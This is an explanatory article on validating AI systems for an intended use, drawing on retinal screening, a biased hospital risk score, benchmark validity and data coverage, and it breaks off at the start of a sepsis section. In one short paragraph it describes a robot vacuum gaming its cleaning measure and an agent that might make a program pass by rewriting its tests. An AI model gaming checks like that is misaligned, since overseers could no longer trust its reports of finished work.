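# Validating AI systems: what makes a system unfit for its intended use

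## Validation, verification and intended use

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it is fit for a particular use. Validation draws on software engineering, medical testing and the theory of measurement that psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. It is needed because a system can run as designed, score well on every test its builders gave it, and still do a poor job for the people who rely on it.

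One example is a clinic that screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Untreated, it can cause blindness. Once a year, a nurse photographs each patient's retinas. A classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, analyzes the photographs and marks each patient "refer" or "do not refer". Patients marked "refer" see an eye specialist. Everyone else goes home until next year, and no doctor looks at their photographs. The clinic is invented, but real systems do this job.

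Suppose the vendor tells the clinic that the classifier is accurate, meaning that its outputs mostly matched the answers specialists had already settled on for a collection of photographs. The clinic's manager needs to know whether patients who need a specialist will see one in time, given her nurses, her camera and a four-month waiting list. The vendor's claim can be true even if they won't. For example, a third of her patients might have cataracts, which blur the photographs, or the classifier might refer so many healthy people that patients who are losing their sight have to wait behind them.

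Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the same distinction in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They discuss a 2016 evaluation in which Gulshan and colleagues compared a classifier with the judgments of ophthalmologists on existing photographs and found few errors. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as good evidence that the classifier can detect "referable" retinopathy (disease bad enough to warrant a specialist) in a photograph, partly because the disease leaves visible marks on the retina. They don't accept it as evidence that the system can guide referrals in a given clinic. To show that, someone would still have to examine disagreement among the graders, image quality, clinical facts that a photograph leaves out, and differences between the study's patients and the clinic's.

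The intended use separates the two claims. It includes the task, people, setting and decision for which someone offers a system, and the role the system's output plays. If a doctor read every photograph and used the classifier only to sort them, the program would be the same but the use would be different, because the doctor could still catch a case the classifier missed.

### Verification and validation

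Engineers had a pair of words for this well before machine learning became common. In the vocabulary of ISO 9000, the quality-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, verification is confirmation through objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is the same kind of confirmation applied to "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) keeps this wording in its online dictionary, where the notes to Electropedia's *verification* (2024) and Electropedia's *validation* (2024) add a plainer gloss. Verification gives confidence that people built the system correctly, and validation gives confidence that they built the correct system. (Electropedia cites the 2015 edition of ISO 9000 as its source. ISO (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modified some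 definitions, and ISO/IEC have a draft specification on verification and validation analysis for AI in particular.)

A contract for the clinic's classifier might require it to answer within thirty seconds, reject files that aren't retinal photographs, and find at least 90% of the diseased eyes in an agreed collection of images. An engineer can verify all of this without visiting the clinic. Validation can't begin until somebody has written down the intended use, which is why *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* puts a clear statement of intended purpose first among its steps.

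People outside engineering use "validated" more loosely. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* describes "is it validated?" as a shorthand question that people interpret differently. A drug company may hear a question about compliance with good-practice rules, while an engineer may hear one about the quality of a sensor's measurements. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, tried to clarify the term for wearable medical sensors. They separated bench tests of the sensor from analytical validation, which checks that the algorithm turns the signal into the right measurement, and from clinical validation, which checks that the measurement identifies or predicts something about the health of a defined group of patients. They also warned that a product can pass all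 of these tests and still be useless if the intended patients can't use it properly in the intended setting. They left usability outside their framework, but under the ISO definition it belongs to validation, because people and setting are part of the use.

Machine learning uses the word "validation" in a different sense, which causes real trouble. Developers build an image classifier by showing it training data, which are photographs labelled with the right answers, and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then compare several versions on a second collection, called the "validation set", to choose settings that training doesn't fix. They run the finished classifier on a test set of photographs kept out of both earlier steps. "Tuning set" is a safer name for the second collection, because a score on it does not validate the system in the ISO sense and overstates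 the system's performance, since the developers picked the version that did best on it.

For *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images, most of them from 2018. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 118 papers, testing alone in 74, and both in 9. In 68 of the papers, the researchers had no held-out test data. A doctor who reads that a system "was validated on 5,000 images" therefore can't tell whether anyone tested the finished product. Kim and colleagues thought that forcing a single usage was probably futile, and asked researchers at least to state early which meaning they intended.

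### Assumptions and requirements

Verification at its strictest ends in a proof. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, set out the form of such a proof in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave it in the same words. With A for the assumptions and R for the requirements, it runs:

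*If the environment satisfies A, then the system's behaviour satisfies R.*

Even if the proof contains no mistake, a verified system can do harm because of a false assumption or a wrong requirement. If its behaviour violated R, A must have been false, because the proof guarantees R wherever A holds. If its behaviour satisfied R, then R was not what people wanted, or not all of it.

Both can happen in the clinic. Suppose A includes the assumption that every photograph comes from the camera model used in testing. The clinic then buys a different model, so A becomes false, and the classifier starts to miss disease it would have caught before. Now suppose R is "refer every patient whose photograph shows referable retinopathy", and the system satisfies it perfectly. A patient's photograph shows signs of a different serious eye disease, which a doctor would probably have noticed. The system returns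 "do not refer" because R doesn't cover that disease.

Russell and colleagues also point out a mixed case, where satisfying R does harm only because A is false. Suppose R requires the system to set aside any blurred photograph and call the patient back. This is sensible if A holds, meaning that blurred photographs are rare and patients return. In a clinic full of elderly people with cataracts, the system satisfies R but produces a long queue of patients whom nobody has examined, some of whom are going blind.

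One example of a plainly wrong requirement comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can also empty its own container. So it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, which scores well on the measure it was given. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The same problem can arise with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. An agent required to make a program pass its tests could do so by rewriting the tests.

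More proof can't show whether the requirement R is the right one. To verify R, an engineer would need to check it against a second formal statement of what is good or desirable, and no such statement exists. Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. People have to find out whether R is right by looking at the work the system is for.

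Even the conditional is hard to establish for learned systems. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its designers know, whereas a robot or a screening system operates in an environment that its designers know only in part. The mathematical guarantees that Russell and colleagues could cite for learning algorithms mostly assumed that all cases come independently from one fixed source, and even then required impractically large samples. The clinic gets test results rather than a proof about its patients. Those results are also conditional, though the condition is usually unstated: if the photographs resemble those in the test set, the error rates should be close to those in the test.

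### What a test result contains

To score the classifier, testers need a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, which here might be the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists. They then calculate sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system marks "refer", and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it marks "do not refer".

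A hypothetical example shows the difference. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have referable retinopathy. The classifier refers 90 of them and misses 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. Of the other 900, it correctly sends home 810 and refers 90, so its specificity is also 90%. The specialist therefore receives 180 patients, half of whom don't need to see her. If she can see only 120, the clinic has 60 more referrals than she can handle, even though both rates are high.

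The share of correct answers doesn't show any of this. A program that referred nobody would be right about 900 of these 1,000 patients, or 90%, the same as the classifier, but its sensitivity would be zero. Many classifiers produce a score and refer everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more sick patients but also sends more healthy people to the specialist. The test data can't determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted appointment, and on how many appointments there are.

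### Reliability, accuracy and validity

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), following the international standards, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A clinic's classifier that works from January to June and begins to fail after an update to the camera's software is not reliable over the year. Reliability is always relative to the requirement, so the robot vacuum is perfectly reliable because it does what was required of it.

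Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the true values, or to values accepted as true. The classifier is accurate to the extent that its "refer" and "do not refer" outputs match the ophthalmologists' verdicts, so by this measure it can be no better than those verdicts. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers always to pair an accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use.

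Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated claim about a system in a stated use. One common part, construct validity, is whether a measure captures the property it is said to capture. It is in doubt if the vendor sells the output as "need for a specialist" but the graders marked only visible retinopathy. Another, external validity, is whether a result found in one setting holds in the setting of use. A sensitivity of 90% at a teaching hospital has external validity for the clinic if the classifier would also catch about 90% of the sick patients there.

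Construct validity is also a problem outside medicine. Developers compare language models (systems that generate text) mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities in the EU's AI Act. Among the questions relevant to that list, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned the reliability of its performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A high average score on such questions may be good evidence about how often a model makes things up, but it leaves out much of what "safety" covers.

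The question "is this model valid?" is therefore incomplete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on a theory of test scores that it credits to Kane. In this theory, validity is a property of how somebody interprets or uses a score, not of the instrument that produced it. The evaluator must first state the inference she wants to draw and the conditions under which it would hold. She must then provide evidence that those conditions hold, which can include subgroup scores, results from other studies and knowledge of the field.

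The classifier's 90% sensitivity can be cited for several claims, and the evidence may support one but not another. "The classifier will find about 90% of referable cases in similar photographs from the same hospitals" needs little beyond a decent test set. "It will find 90% of them in our clinic" also needs evidence about the clinic's cameras and patients. "Using it to decide referrals will save sight" needs all of that, plus evidence about waiting lists, treatment and whether patients turn up. Mukundan and colleagues give a starker example, a hiring model that correctly predicts how long people stay in a job. If an employer reads a low prediction as proof of laziness, the model's accuracy about length of stay does not support that conclusion, however high it is.

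According to Goldsack and colleagues, US medical regulators similarly judge a product by the claims its manufacturer makes for it, not by its capabilities, so a change in the description alone can turn an unregulated product into a medical device. This principle matters more for a general-purpose language model, because the same model may draft letters in one office and answer patients' questions about their medication in another. Evidence that it drafts letters well gives very little support for using it to answer questions about medication.

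### From use to decision

A claim of fitness rests on a chain of steps, and it can break at any of them.

| Link | In the retinal clinic | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Decide which diabetic patients see a specialist | Nobody has said who, where, or what the output decides |
| Target | Referable retinopathy | The target differs from what the clinic cares about |
| Data | Photographs with specialists' grades | The grades are wrong, or whole groups of patients are missing |
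| Trained system | The classifier | It relies on a cue that happens to fit the data, such as a camera's border |
| Test result | Sensitivity and specificity on the test set | The test is too easy, too small, or too close to the training data |
| Behaviour in use | Outputs on this clinic's photographs | The patients, cameras or habits differ from those in the test |
| Decision | Who gets an appointment, and when | Staff ignore the output, or there is no appointment to give |

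Good evidence for one link doesn't make up for a problem in another. More photographs won't correct a wrong target, and even a perfect target is no use if there are no appointments. Evaluators also test some links more often than others. In a review of 84 academic and industry papers cited in *Measurement Without Validity*, 83% evaluated technical performance, 30% included evaluation centred on the people involved, and only 15% did both.

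An AI system can speed up the step it acts on without clearly speeding up the steps that follow. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* summarises a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays from primary care, in which researchers randomised by day whether an AI system moved urgent X-rays up the reading queue. The median time to a report was 34.1 hours with prioritisation and 47.0 hours without it. The time until patients had a CT scan barely changed (ratio between the two arms 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). For time to diagnosis, the ratio was 0.98, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.16, wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss. The trial therefore gives a hospital good evidence for using the system to get faster reports, but not for using it to get earlier diagnoses.

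## Defining the use and choosing what to measure

Before the clinic's manager can judge any evidence about the classifier, somebody has to write down what the classifier is for. "AI screening for diabetic eye disease" is too vague, since it fits a clinic where a doctor checks every photograph as well as one where nobody does. A usable statement of intended use gives the task, the population, the setting, the user, the decision that the output affects, the alternative to the system, the cost of each kind of error, and the uses it excludes. The retinal clinic's might look like this:

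| Part | What the clinic writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect referable diabetic retinopathy in photographs of both retinas |
| Population | Adults with diabetes who come for yearly screening, including those with cataracts, and who don't already see an eye specialist |
| Setting | This clinic, with its present camera and 120 specialist appointments for every 1,000 patients screened |
| User | A nurse who takes the photographs and has no training in grading them |
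| Decision | "Refer" books a specialist appointment. "Do not refer" sends the patient home for a year, and no doctor looks at the photographs |
| Alternative | Posting the photographs to trained graders at a hospital, who answer in six weeks |
| Cost of errors | A patient whose disease the system misses may lose sight before next year's visit. A needless referral uses up an appointment and lengthens everyone else's wait |
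| Excluded uses | Finding other eye diseases, ranking referred patients by urgency, screening children, reading photographs from another camera |

Each row affects what counts as good evidence. A test without cataract patients is of little use to this manager, because her population includes them. A classifier that finds 90% of cases is worse than the current process if the hospital's graders find 95% and a six-week delay does no harm, but it is a big improvement if half of the patients never hear back from the hospital.

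How serious each kind of error is has to be written down before anyone picks a cut-off. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 10 of 100 sick patients and referred 90 healthy people. With a lower cut-off, it might miss 5 and refer 180 healthy people. That is five more cases caught and 90 more wasted appointments, or 18 for each extra case. The manager may accept that trade, but the lower cut-off refers 275 people in all and the specialist can see only 120, so the statement also has to specify what happens to the other 155.

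Ranking by urgency is on the excluded list because a booking clerk with a long queue would be tempted to put the patients with the highest scores first. A high score might only mean that the photograph was sharp and the disease easy to see. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit stated only in technical documentation may have little effect on what people do, and want such limits built into interfaces and staff procedures. Here, that could mean hiding the score from the clerk. They would also have the clinic name who must answer when a patient challenges a result, and list the changes that would require it to validate the system again, such as a new model or a different group of patients.

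### Health spending as a stand-in for health

Even when a statement of use names the right goal, developers can build a system that pursues a different one. This usually happens because nobody has recorded the thing that matters, so the developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that takes its place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uncovered the best-known case, in American hospitals.

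Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and identify those with the greatest needs. Outside researchers can rarely examine such software. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later records from a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

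The researchers tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. With R for the score, Y for an outcome such as the number of chronic illnesses, and E for the average, a fair score should satisfy:

*E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]*

The two sides roughly matched when Y was the cost of a patient's care, but not when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

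The developers had trained the algorithm to predict spending. This was an understandable choice because sicker people cost more, but Black patients received less care for the same illness. Across the whole sample, they had 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. They also made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

To find out how much this mattered for enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients whom the hospital would enrol automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures need by the number of chronic conditions and relies on the hospitals' assumption that the neediest patients benefit most from the programme. If that assumption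 is wrong, even a perfect measure of need would be the wrong target.

According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, the team took the findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they then built a version that predicted a mix of cost and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* is one of the later papers to treat the case as a standard example of "label bias". This bias occurs when the label a model learns to predict differs from the outcome people care about in a way that disadvantages one group.

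A held-out test set wouldn't have exposed the problem, because its labels were costs too. The same could happen with the retinal classifier if the vendor labelled each photograph by whether the patient later received laser treatment. Patients who needed treatment but couldn't get to a hospital would be labelled healthy, and the classifier could score very well while sending home people like them.

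### From "likely to leave" to "not diligent" to "rejected"

In the hospital case, people could count illnesses and compare them with the score, but employers often want to know about things that are harder to check. In the full version of Mukundan and colleagues' hiring example, an employer wants to automatically reject applicants who the model predicts will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence.

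An employer using the forecast "this applicant will probably leave within a year" has to define leaving, since resignations, dismissals and people who drop out of the records are different outcomes. The employer also has outcomes only for people it hired under its old hiring process. It doesn't know how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed, so good performance on past employees doesn't establish good performance on everyone who applies.

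Now suppose the forecast holds up. "She isn't diligent" still doesn't follow, because people also leave over bad working conditions or a better offer elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues show that more data of the same kind can't settle the matter. Let *o* be everything the employer recorded, including who left, and *z* the hidden trait. Any theory about how the trait relates to the records is a conditional probability *q(z | o)*, and it gives the joint distribution:

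*p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)*

Summing this over all values of *z* gives *p(o)* for any *q*. So the theory that early leavers are lazy and the theory that they had terrible managers can fit the records equally well, and more records won't help the employer choose between them. The employer needs another kind of evidence, such as a direct assessment of how people work or a look at which managers lose staff.

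Even if a system accurately predicts which applicants would later leave, rejecting them may not improve recruitment. If most of the people who left had worked for the same bad manager, for example, the employer would be rejecting good applicants while leaving that manager in place.

Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence everywhere, including in the reasons it gives applicants and its guidance to managers. They would not allow automatic rejection until the employer had evidence about real applicants and the policy's effects, perhaps from a supervised trial or a comparison with a validated test of the work. They would also let applicants explain circumstances, such as a career break, that make the comparison with past employees misleading. They say the employer would need to validate interviews too if it went back to them.

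### Tasks that no data can support

The employer could save part of its plan by narrowing its claim and gathering better evidence, but some systems can't be saved that way. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works at all.

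Suppose a vendor offers the employer a program that is meant to detect honesty from a photograph of the applicant's face. The vendor could easily collect 100,000 portraits, pay people to rate how honest each face looks, and train a classifier that matches the ratings on new portraits. If every step of the engineering were sound, the program would be good at predicting which faces people trust, but more portraits would not enable it to detect honesty unless honesty shows in the face.

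Retinopathy is different because the disease damages blood vessels that a camera can photograph. Anyone writing a statement of intended use should be able to give a similar reason to think the input carries information about the target. Lawmakers have occasionally acted when such a reason was missing. As Mukundan and colleagues report, the EU's AI Act cites scientific limitations of systems that infer emotions from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice), and it bans their use in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

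### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Even when a task is possible and the target is right, people can't write down everything they want. An ophthalmologist can recognise referable retinopathy, but she couldn't write a rule for it in terms of pixel brightness. So the vendor gives the learning program labelled examples instead, and where the examples leave a choice open, training settles it in a way that nobody chose.

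With language models, most of the specification is a prompt, the written instructions that a developer gives the model. Developers leave things out of prompts, as people do in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats such gaps as a common feature of human language. For example, a developer who writes a prompt for a travel assistant hopes that the model will mention the visa when it books a trip to China, as a human assistant would without being told.

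In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each from existing prompts, a language model's brainstorming and an analysis of errors. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements and checked the outputs against all 20, using scripts or a language model as the judge. In a sample checked by hand, people agreed with the model judges 95.6% of the time.

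The models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Developers are also most likely to forget the second kind. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt cut accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

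Model updates are more worrying for validation. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. A developer who tested the travel assistant in May would have had an assistant that behaved differently in August, even if the prompt hadn't changed.

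Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't work very well. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also failed to follow many that had no obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues got better results with a search procedure that selected which requirements to state and left out those the model already met by default. On Llama 3.3, it raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by over 40%.

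These models are old and the prompts were synthetic, so readers shouldn't apply the percentages to a current product. The practical advice doesn't depend on them. Developers should keep a full list of requirements outside the prompt, test all of them whether or not the prompt states them, and rerun the tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. The list will still be incomplete, because some requirements won't have occurred to anyone.

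### General-purpose models and their benchmarks

A company that releases a general-purpose language model can't fill in a table like the clinic's because it doesn't know who will use the model, for what, or what they would have done without it. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), one consequence is that people misunderstand what such a model can do and rely on it too much. The report added that some failures appear only in realistic use, so even an informative evaluation of the model may not support firm statements about a product.

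Developers offer benchmark scores for abilities such as "reasoning" or "coding" instead of evidence that the model is fit for a particular use. They leave each buyer to work out what a score implies for her own job. The score is useful to her only if the benchmark measures the ability in question and her job requires that ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers support the first of these conditions, construct validity. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its designers claimed. Most designers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of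 "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty, and 53.4% included evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Bean and colleagues use a maths contest to show how a poor choice of questions can mislead. Contestants in the American AIME exam can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's high score on them is therefore weak evidence that it can do arithmetic with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used problem set, a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, but they are doubtful when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

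When two reviewers coded the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, including some influential ones.

Statistics can help test what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Convergent validity requires scores on different tests of the same ability to rise and fall together across models. Discriminant validity requires those scores to correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. If four maths benchmarks correlate with one another no more strongly than with a test of French, they probably aren't measuring anything specific to maths.

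Agreement between measures can also mislead. In the hospital case, health spending would have passed a simple convergence check because it correlates strongly with illness, but the racial gap would have remained. Mukundan and colleagues note more generally that several indicators may agree because they share the same bias. Evaluators still have to explain why the indicators should track the property they are meant to measure.

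### Matching the evidence to the claim

Buyers can't wait for perfect benchmarks, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use imperfect ones. The first step is to decide whether the claim someone wants to make is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the benchmark measured.

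They apply this to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't easily give the answers. Suppose a model scores well on GPQA.

If the claim is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, the benchmark measures almost exactly that. The evaluator has to check that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds for similar questions outside the benchmark.

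To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, she also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on other measures, such as real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

The claim that "the model can reason" requires much more evidence. GPQA scores would have to agree with other tests of reasoning, and the evaluator would have to separate reasoning from memory and subject knowledge. To then claim that "the model can diagnose patients", the evaluator would need to show how scientific reasoning relates to medical reasoning, and how medical reasoning relates to diagnosis. Psychologists call a map of such relations a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation mostly lacks one.

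In practice, a buyer with a particular job in mind will often do better to skip the abstract ability and measure the job. She still has to choose the right measure. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment that Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand high-school students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those students did better during practice, and then did worse than the control group once they had to work without it. A school that measured the practice scores would have concluded that the tool helped students learn. (A version with safeguards designed for tutoring largely avoided the harm.)

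### Does a useful prediction need a construct?

Some testing specialists think this attention to constructs is excessive. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that the evidence a test needs depends on what people use it for. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on a linear algebra exam, a university can use the olympiad scores for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is.

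An insurer that wanted to set next year's budget could have used the hospital algorithm unchanged, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The insurer would have needed to check that the cost records were sound and that the patients resembled its own, but it wouldn't have needed a theory of health.

The hospital used the same number to decide who got a nurse. That decision made sense only if a high score meant great need, so the score had to measure need, even though the algorithm's developers could predict costs without measuring it. Likewise, the employer can forecast departures without any view about character, but once it rejects people for lacking diligence, it has to show that it measured diligence.

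Mukundan and colleagues accept that a randomised trial can give strong evidence of benefit without anyone understanding the model. A defender of pure prediction could therefore argue that the hospital doesn't need to know what the score means, and should instead randomise which patients get places by score and see whether they do better. But whoever runs the trial has to choose an outcome to measure. If the hospital counted lower spending as success, it would face the same problem it had before the trial.

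## Whether the data are adequate

The clinic now has a statement of use and a target, referable retinopathy. The manager also needs to know whether the vendor's photographs for training and testing the classifier suit that use.

Data are adequate for an intended use if they contain what is needed to build a system for that use, or to support a claim about how the system performs there. If a classifier's training photographs include no patients with cataracts, it will probably make more mistakes on such patients, and testing will not reveal this if the test photographs include none either. Developers often split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so a group that is missing from one is usually missing from the other.

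### Coverage and proportions

A classifier's operating conditions are the inputs, users and circumstances it has to work with. For the clinic, they include cloudy lenses, a nurse in her first week and whatever camera is available. Data cover these conditions if they include enough cases of each, and are representative if the cases also occur in roughly the same proportions as at the clinic.

Suppose the vendor tested the classifier on 1,000 photographs, 50 of them from patients with cataracts. It got 30 of those 50 right (60%) and 920 of the other 950 (about 97%). That makes 950 right out of 1,000, so the brochure gives an accuracy of 95%. A reader of the brochure can't tell that the classifier was wrong about two in five patients with cataracts.

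At the clinic, a third of the patients have cataracts. If the classifier is as accurate on each group there as it was in the test, its overall accuracy will be about 85%. The manager can work this out if the vendor reports accuracy separately for each group, so wrong proportions are fairly easy to correct.

A missing group is much harder to deal with. Suppose the vendor's hospitals throw away blurred photographs. If the vendor collects 100,000 photographs from them instead of 1,000, it will still have no blurred ones. It can state the accuracy on sharp photographs more precisely, because chance matters less in a large sample, but the manager will learn nothing more about her cataract patients until somebody collects blurred photographs too.

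### Data collected in passing

The clinic can fill the gap by photographing its own patients. Developers of recommender systems and language models often can't collect the data they lack, because they depend on whatever people happened to rate, buy or write. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, calls this passive data collection and argues that it can invalidate the usual held-out test, however carefully developers run it.

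A service may want to predict how every user would rate every film. Its data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most cells are empty. If *k* underlying factors, such as a liking for violence or for old films, explain all the ratings, the table has rank *k*. With 50 factors, a user who has rated 20 films gives the service 20 equations for 50 unknowns. Many different sets of tastes fit her ratings perfectly but lead to different predictions for the films she hasn't rated.

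The films need enough ratings too. Nickel therefore looks at the *k*-core, the largest group of users and films in which each member has at least *k* ratings linking it to others in the group. If some users or films fall outside it, many complete tables fit all the recorded ratings and differ in the empty cells. He calls each one a possible world. A test is valid in his sense if:

*P(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ*

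Here θ is the error estimated from the test, *L* is the true error over all the cases that matter, ε is the difference the developer can tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The probability is taken over the possible worlds. When the *k*-core leaves out part of the table, no model and no way of estimating the error can meet this condition for the table as a whole. Holding back some of the ratings as a test set doesn't help, because every possible world also fits those ratings.

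This would matter little if most users rated hundreds of films, but ratings usually follow a power law, in which a few people rate a great deal and most rate very little. For *n* users, Nickel shows that the expected number *V* for whom a valid test is possible satisfies:

*E[V] ≤ n u(k) k^(−α)*

The exponent α describes how quickly heavy raters become rare, and *u(k)* is a slowly changing factor. With values that match the Book-Crossing dataset of book ratings, a valid test is possible for at most 58.8% of users if tastes have 10 factors, 11.3% if they have 20, and 0.2% if they have 100.

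Nickel also tried this on MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. He built 100 tables of rank 50 that all matched the recorded ratings almost exactly. In the empty cells, the median difference between two tables was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. With 60 factors, the condition for a valid test held for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

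Collecting more ratings in the same way would be far too slow, because most new ratings come from the same active users. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, it would take an average of at least 2 × 10²¹ observations to see a randomly chosen item once.

Nickel's conclusion depends on what the developer wants to know and what she may assume. A film service could object that it cares only about films that people are likely to watch, not about every pair of user and film. Nickel accepts that a test can be valid for cases like the recorded ones. It is easier to dispute his assumption that the developer knows almost nothing beyond the number of factors and has to treat every table that fits the recorded ratings as equally likely. She knows more than that, for instance that people who enjoyed a film often enjoy its sequel. Nickel replies that she can't use the same ratings to check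 such beliefs without arguing in a circle. That seems right, but she could collect other evidence, for example by paying a random sample of users to watch and rate randomly chosen films.

He extends the argument to language models that answer factual questions, since people write far more about some facts than others. Good answers about famous people and places would then be poor evidence of how well a model answers questions about the many obscure ones. He proposes collecting more data for the parts of the table that have little, perhaps with help from the people it describes.

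### The right answers in sepsis

If the ophthalmologists who graded the test photographs graded 5% of them wrongly, a perfect classifier would score 95%, and a classifier that had learned to make the same mistakes could score higher.

Sepsis is a harder case because doctors define it in several ways. It is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

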